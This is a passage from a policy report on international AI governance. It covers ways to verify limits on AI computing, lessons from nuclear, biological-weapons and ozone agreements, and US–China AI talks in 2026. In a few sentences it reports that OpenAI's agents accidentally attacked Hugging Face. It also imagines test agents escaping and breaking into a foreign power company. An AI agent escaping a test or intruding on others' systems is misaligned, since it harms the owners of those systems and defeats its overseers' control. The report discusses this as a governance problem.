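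Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, not counting the people who build and supply the data centres. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch its members closely, and in an authoritarian state, fear of punishment would deter many whistleblowers. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will know about it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, though someone would have to check that the developers had done so.

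Interviews and intelligence would also be the main way to detect secret research on algorithms, because it uses too little computing power to show up in chip counts or data-centre monitoring. An agreement that restricts such research, as MIRI's draft does, would therefore be much harder to verify than one that only limits large training runs.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

To prove it is obeying the rules, a developer may have to show inspectors its model, data and code, which are what a rival would most like to steal. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political difficulty for some agreements.

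One proposal is a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together. A developer's own data centre would first record a cryptographic commitment, a short code that commits the developer to specific data without revealing it. The developer would later send the encrypted data to the neutral site, where a computer would check that the data matched the commitment and test whether the work complied with the rules. Inspectors would receive only a pass or fail, which would reveal little to a rival about how advanced the model was. This would also reduce the risk that inspection intensifies a close race. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing on a small scale with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

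Both sides would have to trust the neutral site's hardware, and one break-in could expose several developers' secrets. Harack and colleagues call for a detailed plan for such a site, and for research into whether confidential computing could withstand highly skilled attackers.

Compliance is hardest to check for military AI. A government could move prohibited training to military data centres if an agreement exempted them, but inspectors allowed into those centres might learn about weapons, intelligence targets or war plans. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors could enter without seeing it. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort. A ban on certain AI weapons would therefore be harder to verify than a limit on training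 in data centres.

A rival could also use a register of data centres to choose targets for sabotage. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

### Must an agreement wait for the technology?

Estimates of how soon each method could be ready vary widely:

| Method | Time needed | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
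| Locating large data centres | Days or weeks | Scher and colleagues |
| Informants, leaks and interviews | Less than a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Demonstration version of the traffic gateway | A few months for a small team of engineers | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Possibly several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Re-running declared training | No date; more research needed | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
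| New security features inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| A full system for checking rules on computing in data centres | A few years, with serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

Baker and colleagues are more cautious than Harack and colleagues about using monitoring devices outside the chip. Both groups think companies could add these devices to existing data centres, but Baker and colleagues say precise monitoring might require one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Tapping all the traffic between chips would also require redesigned hardware. The two positions are compatible if engineers can build a first version of the devices in months but need years to install them everywhere and make them secure.

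The researchers disagree more sharply about what governments should do in the meantime. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify a joint project today, because its members would see how it used their resources, but could not yet verify limits on computing in data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that such limits would be hard to agree on or sustain while rivals can't check them, which would mean that serious limits probably have to wait. It recommends that the US government set up a dedicated verification project now.

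Under MIRI's draft, checks would start sooner, with cruder methods. In the monitored data centres the draft requires, states would switch off any chips whose work inspectors could not check. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for known sites, because it is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than to find out what it is computing. But useful chips would stand idle until better methods were ready, giving governments and companies a strong reason to resist. Switching off chips at known sites also does not address hidden sites, where MIRI's low cap makes the inspectors' task hardest.

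Registration of new chips can begin before this argument is settled. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, each year's new chips would provide about 1.5 times as much computing power as all earlier ones combined, so a register started today would cover most of the world's AI computing power within about a year. Each year of delay would add another large batch of chips for inspectors to trace after the sale.

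## What does the history of controlling dangerous technology show?

Governments have previously had to choose between keeping a lead and agreeing on limits. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for only four years, and it did not dominate the Soviet Union. A plan to put atomic energy under international control failed in 1946, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The two most successful agreements, on the spread of nuclear weapons and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked partly because powerful states pressed or paid others to join.

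### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and had a monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that during this period the American generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and that even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war.

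The United States gained less power from its monopoly on atomic bombs than one might expect. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and had trouble assembling and delivering them. Its planners did not know where many Soviet facilities were. It had sent most of its soldiers home, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe in a war. The bomb also brought little diplomatic leverage. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to international control after he found that the monopoly wasn't helping him in negotiations.

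American officials also thought they had more time. In October 1946 US intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and according to the CIA that estimate hardly changed before the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, analysts considered mid-1950 possible but thought a bomb unlikely before mid-1953. The CIA's director later said the estimate had been off by only a "few months", which is fair only if measured from the earliest date. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had been more accurate when they warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

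This overconfidence made a preventive war seem less urgent, but it also made officials less interested in arms control, because they expected to stay ahead in any race. Zaidi and Dafoe think better intelligence about the Soviet programme might have led to an attack. Their account gives some historical support to the formal models in which knowing that a rival is close makes a race more dangerous.

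Secrecy did not protect the US lead on the atomic bomb for long. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and in August 1945 the US government published a technical account of the bomb, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this spying that a leading AI project should not put off its safety work until just before it succeeds, because rivals would be too close behind by then.

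The United States, as the leading state, chose restraint in these years without any agreement, though its weakness made the choice easier. This is only limited evidence about AI. The American lead in AI is months rather than years, and China already has advanced models, so the United States has no monopoly to use. But a state with a decisive AI system could run as many copies as its chips allowed, whereas the United States had to build bombs one at a time. The episode shows that a leader may hesitate to use its advantage, but it doesn't show that a leader in AI would be unable to use one.

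### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered, on conditions, to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, whose consultants included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, drew up the first version of the plan in March. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The United States would hand over its bombs only in the final stage. The Authority's plants would be spread among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed. *AI 2040* applies similar reasoning to data centres.

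President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN that June. Historians differ on how much Baruch changed. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes one major change, a demand that violators always be punished, with no country able to veto the punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe also consider it important that Baruch left uranium mining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. The United States could therefore have learned what resources the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process, having given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

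The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. The two governments also argued at length about the veto, but it mattered little, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could only go to war or accept the violation. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept them from taking effect.

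One explanation for the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan is that its terms were unfair. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The other explanation is that Stalin would have refused any terms. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from Stalin's files to show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But he wanted the inspection to operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and he had been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

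Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes was enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. They doubt better policymaking would have saved it, and suggest that much larger changes might have, such as equal military power or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race. Stalin apparently feared neither the bomb's effects nor an arms race. If they are right, fairer terms are necessary for an agreement on AI but may not be enough.

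Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the period, several of which bear on AI:

- After a shock, governments can adopt proposals that would normally seem extreme. Even Baruch's weakened plan, which became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, would have had an international body own or manage any atomic activity that could threaten world security.
- Some support is cynical. Baruch's team wanted international control only if the United States made no substantial compromise.
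- Domestic politics can decide who negotiates. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, although he knew little about atomic energy.
- Inspection may threaten the country it covers. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine checks thorough enough for Washington that Moscow would not have seen as a threat to its existence. Neutral data centres are an attempt to solve this problem for AI.
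- Trying to cooperate has costs even if the talks fail. Negotiators may reveal secrets, offend allies or raise public hopes.

They warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one. Still, it is a bad precedent for proposals that ask China to accept inspection early while the United States keeps its advantage until the end. The Chinese government could see both Amodei's coalition and Forethought's joint project, with its American majority, as proposals of this kind.

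### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 21 March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). There are now nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and described what might happen without one. That summer the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all tests except those underground. The difference between his warning and what happened therefore does not measure the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), although people often credit the treaty for that difference.

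The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It lets the five countries that had tested a bomb by then keep their weapons, while all other members promise not to acquire any. In return, those members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian facilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this division of labour as a model for AI, with a treaty to set the commitments and a separate agency to verify them.

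Pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs. When South Korea and Taiwan pursued nuclear weapons anyway in the 1970s, the United States threatened to withdraw its support. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa, and both countries pressed South Africa not to use it.

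Historians disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. Those who stress alliances can point to South Korea and Taiwan, where American threats mattered more than signing the treaty. But Sweden gave up its weapons programme without a formal ally, which suggests that cost, public opinion and the growing norm against these weapons also mattered. The treaty also failed in some cases. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a weapons programme while a member, and the IAEA gained stronger powers after inspectors uncovered it in 1991.

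The NPT combined agreement with the power of leading states. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They see no comparable understanding about AI between the United States and China.

The treaty did not stop the arms race between the superpowers. They had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, and their arsenals kept growing until the 1980s. A similar bargain on AI could keep dangerous systems away from small states and terrorists while the United States and China continued to race. It would reduce misuse, but would do much less to prevent loss of control of AI or a war between the two countries.

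### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the government destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The country lost little by doing so, because it already had nuclear weapons, its advisers doubted that germs would be reliable in battle, and it did not want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

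The American decision made it easier to agree on the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The convention bans developing or possessing biological weapons, but it did not create a body to carry out inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded the weapons programme it had agreed to end. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to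 Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Historians still debate why the Soviet government cheated. Some officials seem to have believed that the American renunciation was a trick. Soviet scientists and generals also had their own reasons for wanting a large, well-funded programme. Inspections might have eased the officials' suspicion, but they would have been difficult because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

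The United States, the leading state, kept its promise to give up biological weapons, but neither its example nor the Biological Weapons Convention restrained its main rival, the Soviet Union. This is evidence against relying on an American slowdown in AI to produce a Chinese one. However, the United States hardly wanted biological weapons, so pausing AI would be a stronger signal because it would be giving up more. The owner of a data centre, like the owner of a biological laboratory, can switch from permitted to prohibited work without changing the building. Insiders revealed the Soviet violation only 17 years after the convention opened for signature, which would be far too late for AI.

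### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and in 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the production and use of CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out completely.

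DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed regulation for years but accepted international limits in 1986. It may have had a commercial motive, since it had worked on substitutes that would sell only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. The scientific evidence may also have persuaded the company. In March 1988, days after a major scientific review, it promised to stop making CFCs. These explanations are compatible, because the science made regulation likely and the substitutes made it easier for DuPont to accept.

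Other countries had good reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. It restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out could lose both suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 governments agreed to set up a fund to pay for converting their factories. China and India joined after that agreement. Every UN member eventually ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out nearly all the chemicals it first covered.

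Members could also detect cheating without inspecting factories. In 2018 scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

American leadership and international agreement reinforced each other in cutting CFCs, but the incentives were unusually favorable. The US government estimated that the country would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, mainly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. In terms of the formal models, restraint was the better choice whatever other countries did. The US government does not see restraint on AI that way. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but AI companies have no similar substitute for more capable systems, because greater capability is what they sell.

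### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

Four conditions recur in these agreements, though none of the successes depended on all four.

| Case | Few producers | Visible facilities or effects | Leader willing to be bound | Shared fear after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Not inside the Soviet Union | Only in the last stage | No, since Stalin was not deterred |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Mostly | Barely, since it kept its weapons | Yes, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and China's first test in 1964 |
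| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Yes | Weak |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the ozone hole |
| Advanced AI in 2026 | At the frontier | Only the largest data centres | Not the US government | Partly |

AI comes closest to meeting the first condition. A few companies build the best models, and even fewer make the chips. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states funded and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private firms lead in AI and would probably continue whatever governments did. The ozone case suggests that private ownership is not the main obstacle, because governments can regulate a few large companies. Copying is a bigger problem. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the number of potential users no longer depends on the number of producers. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent to this kind of release.

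Researchers disagree about whether AI is visible enough to inspect. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear facilities are observable and serve a narrow industry, but military and civilian AI are often the same system, so inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", which would use watermarks or separate hardware to make military systems recognisable. Companies that complied would gain access to government contracts and markets. Hatz cites a more hopeful study by Baker, who argues that if states monitor chips and prepare early, they could reduce the problem to one that nuclear inspectors have already managed.

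The disagreement is partly about what an agreement would limit. Vaynman and Volpe's objection is very serious for a ban on military AI, because inspectors would have to tell military systems from civilian ones. A cap on all large training runs would avoid this problem by applying whatever the model is for. But it would also restrict useful civilian AI, so governments would give up some economic growth to make inspection easier.

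The condition most clearly missing is the leading state's willingness to accept limits, since President Trump has rejected international ones. Zaidi and Dafoe give a reason this may be harder to change than it was with nuclear weapons. Once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack, more bombs add little, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Competition over AI may therefore never reach the kind of stalemate that made the NPT possible. Fear of losing control of AI could also make an agreement possible, but only if leaders believe that their own AI endangers them as much as a rival's does.

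A shock might create that belief, depending on its kind. The ozone hole gave states a common problem because nobody could gain from it. Hiroshima showed that the atomic bomb was both a danger and an advantage, and Stalin responded that same month by speeding up his own programme. An AI accident that hurt its makers would be more like the ozone hole, while an American military victory won with AI would be more like Hiroshima and might push China to race harder. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was accidental and led companies to pause for weeks, but it was too small to change the president's policy.

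### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Many critics think nuclear weapons are the wrong model for AI. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, advances faster and depends more on private companies, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. The critics particularly dislike proposals for an "IAEA for AI". They note that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules, and that inspectors can't weigh software as they do uranium.

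Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of plans that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because software is easy to copy is also useful.

This is a good argument for studying nuclear history but a weaker one for copying nuclear institutions, which Hatz does not recommend. She included only works that drew on nuclear history for insights about AI, so most of the writers she reviewed already thought the comparison worthwhile. Her review therefore cannot show how often the comparison has misled politicians, for instance by making them think of AI as a weapon that one side must get first. Most of the scholars she covers reject the term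 "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though many accept it for military uses.

Some of the differences make agreement on AI look easier. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that today's great powers had more information about one another and less directly opposed interests. American and Chinese companies trade with each other, and their researchers read the same papers, unlike the scientists who built the American and Soviet bombs.

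## What have governments agreed so far?

Between 2023 and early December 2026, governments signed several declarations on AI, opened one treaty for signature and set up bodies to share research. The United States and China agreed to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. No published agreement between states limits how powerful AI may become or how fast companies may develop it.

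| What states agreed | Who joined | Does it bind them? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2023:** principles for responsible military use of AI | The United States and, in time, more than 50 others, but not China | No | No |
| **October 2023:** a code of conduct for AI developers | The G7 group of rich democracies | No | Companies can report on themselves |
| **November 2023:** the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No | No |
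| **May 2024:** the Seoul statement on thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | No | No |
| **September 2024:** a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights | The EU, the United States, Britain and others, but not China | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it takes effect | Members report to one another |
| **November 2024:** human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | No | No |
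| **November 2024:** a network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU, but not China | No | Members test models together, but not one another's compliance |
| **February 2025:** the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, including China, but not the United States or Britain | No | No |
| **August 2025:** a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | The UN General Assembly | No | The panel assesses the science, not what states do |
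| **February 2026:** the New Delhi declaration, mainly on spreading AI's benefits | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No | No |
| **September 2026:** a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | The United States and China | No | No |
| **November 2026:** human involvement in major military decisions | The United States and China, by the American account | No published text | No |

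### Summits, a treaty and the United Nations

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, American and Chinese officials joined in warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments there also backed a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it. The report gives governments a shared account of the evidence, including where scientists disagree, but recommends no policy.

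The Seoul summit came closest to setting limits on AI. Governments said they would work out thresholds beyond which a model's abilities would pose severe risks. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep such risks below a threshold. But the companies set their own thresholds and can change their rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

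Later summits moved away from this work. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement even though it said little about catastrophic risk. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, when the main subjects were access and growth. The number of signatories roughly tripled from Bletchley to New Delhi, but the subject changed from preventing disaster to sharing benefits, so wide support for the later texts is poor evidence that governments support restraint.

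The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. It requires states that join to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members. It could restrain a government that wanted to use AI against its own citizens, but states may exempt activities that protect national security, where governments would be most tempted to use AI this way. The convention does not cover national defence or set a cap on training.

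The network of safety institutes does more practical work. Its members have tested models together to learn why laboratories in different countries get different results. In December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. Common test methods would be useful under almost any agreement to limit AI, but China is not involved in developing them.

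The UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly Global Dialogue, and confined both to non-military AI. The panel writes an annual report that summarises research without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva that July. The Assembly designed it to end in a summary by its two co-chairs, so even a successful meeting would produce shared views rather than commitments.

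The UN Security Council can bind states, but on AI it has so far mainly heard briefings. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors there on AI's risks, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The briefing created no obligations for states. The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution, so the Council can pass one only on terms both governments accept.

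### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

When Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). They also chartered a Board of Trade to deal with "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, observes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that this left AI and advanced chips "outside the room". A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credits the summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework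 for bilateral strategic dialogue". Both can be right, because the two governments were more willing to discuss AI than to negotiate over it.

Chinese and American officials held preparatory talks on AI just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. At these talks, covered in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. After the visit, each government published its own account of the result. The table compares the American wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

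| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel", still to be set up | The same |
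| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to it | Not among the eight points |

The texts are so similar that negotiators probably agreed on the wording together, so it is unlikely that either side invented the deal. They differ mainly over the name. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

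If a future agreement restricted "super intelligence" without defining it, one government could read the term in Trump's broad sense, which includes chatbots, while the other could read it as covering no existing system.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident and pass on what engineers needed to stop the agents. But a government that really had attacked could make the same call, so the explanation would be credible only with technical evidence. The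 two governments would also have to decide in advance whether a company's accident counts as an incident and how soon they must report it.

The Americans set limits on the talks. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi used the visit to urge that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

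The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue should also prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". But he warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

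The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed it in September, but the two countries still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) attributes this to people Reuters interviewed about the preparations. A telephone line or secure mailbox is easy to set up, so the delay more likely arose because the two countries had not settled what to report and who should answer.

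Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In that hour, they discussed trade, Iran and Taiwan as well as AI. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

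The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi's public remarks are consistent with it but don't mention the military.

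Without a text, outsiders cannot tell how much the leaders ruled out. Bessent's descriptions differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a target. But he also said the understanding meant that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a human to order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because it would cover an officer who has five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation.

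Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He said China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents. The United States is moving in the same direction. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a republished Epoch Times article, reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Such a command could comply with the loosest version of the understanding without changing anything.

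The 2024 Biden–Xi statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. If Bessent's account is accurate, the 2026 understanding extends the same principle to conventional war, but there may be no agreement if Chinese officials remember the conversation differently.

Trump went further than Bessent in speaking of "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders did not go into a definition of superintelligence. Neither government has published a list of the guardrails.

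It is also unclear whether the new dialogue has held a working session. The September texts include a promise of an exchange in or by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the promise was technically kept, but a one-hour meeting between two presidents is a poor substitute for specialists comparing test results.

### First steps, or talk that costs nothing?

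People who see the dialogue and the incident channel as first steps can point to the Cold War. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. They agreed to a partial nuclear test ban that August and to the first limits on their nuclear arsenals in 1972. Officials who talk regularly learn what the other side fears and which words mean the same thing in both languages. The dialogue and the incident channel also resemble the opening stage of MIRI's plan for a moratorium.

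This precedent shows that modest steps can come before limits, but not that the steps cause the limits. Fear left over from the missile crisis may have produced both the hotline and the test ban. The first limits on arsenals came nine years after the hotline, and both sides kept building weapons throughout. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, nine years would be far too long to wait for limits on AI.

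A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though their ministries already had a telephone link. Beijing has suspended military talks at other times to show displeasure, so a channel may fail in the kind of crisis governments created it for.

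Sceptics can also point out that neither country has given anything up. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls, and Bessent said of the race, "We must stay ahead." He told CNBC that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He also blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks, although OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face that summer. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

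Talking can achieve little if the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma, regular contact could help each believe that the other would hold back. A joint pause may also depend on the two governments judging the danger similarly, and the dialogue might show whether they do.

So far the evidence on limits to AI development fits the sceptical reading better, because no limits exist and neither government has said it is negotiating any. The evidence on the danger of war is more mixed. A working channel between the two governments could stop an accident from becoming a conflict even if both countries raced as fast as they could, though it would do almost nothing to keep their AI under control.

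Trump's hostility to global rules doesn't rule out a bargain between two presidents. He and Kratsios object to international bodies with power over American companies, and such a bargain would not need one. Trump's remark about "moderate regulations" came within days of his APEC speech against global regulation, but the two are consistent if he meant rules that each country would apply at home.

The next occasion for talks is the G20 summit of large economies on 14 and 15 December, at a Trump family resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year there, and AsiaOne expects tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January, to be left to them. With those issues to settle, the two leaders may again discuss AI for only part of an hour.

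The wider G20 is unlikely to add much. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the United States, as host, has cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks and made AI innovation one of three main themes. The United States also planned to press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026). If they agree, any limits on advanced AI will have to come directly from the United States and China, or from countries willing to act without them.

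## Can states other than the United States and China change the outcome?

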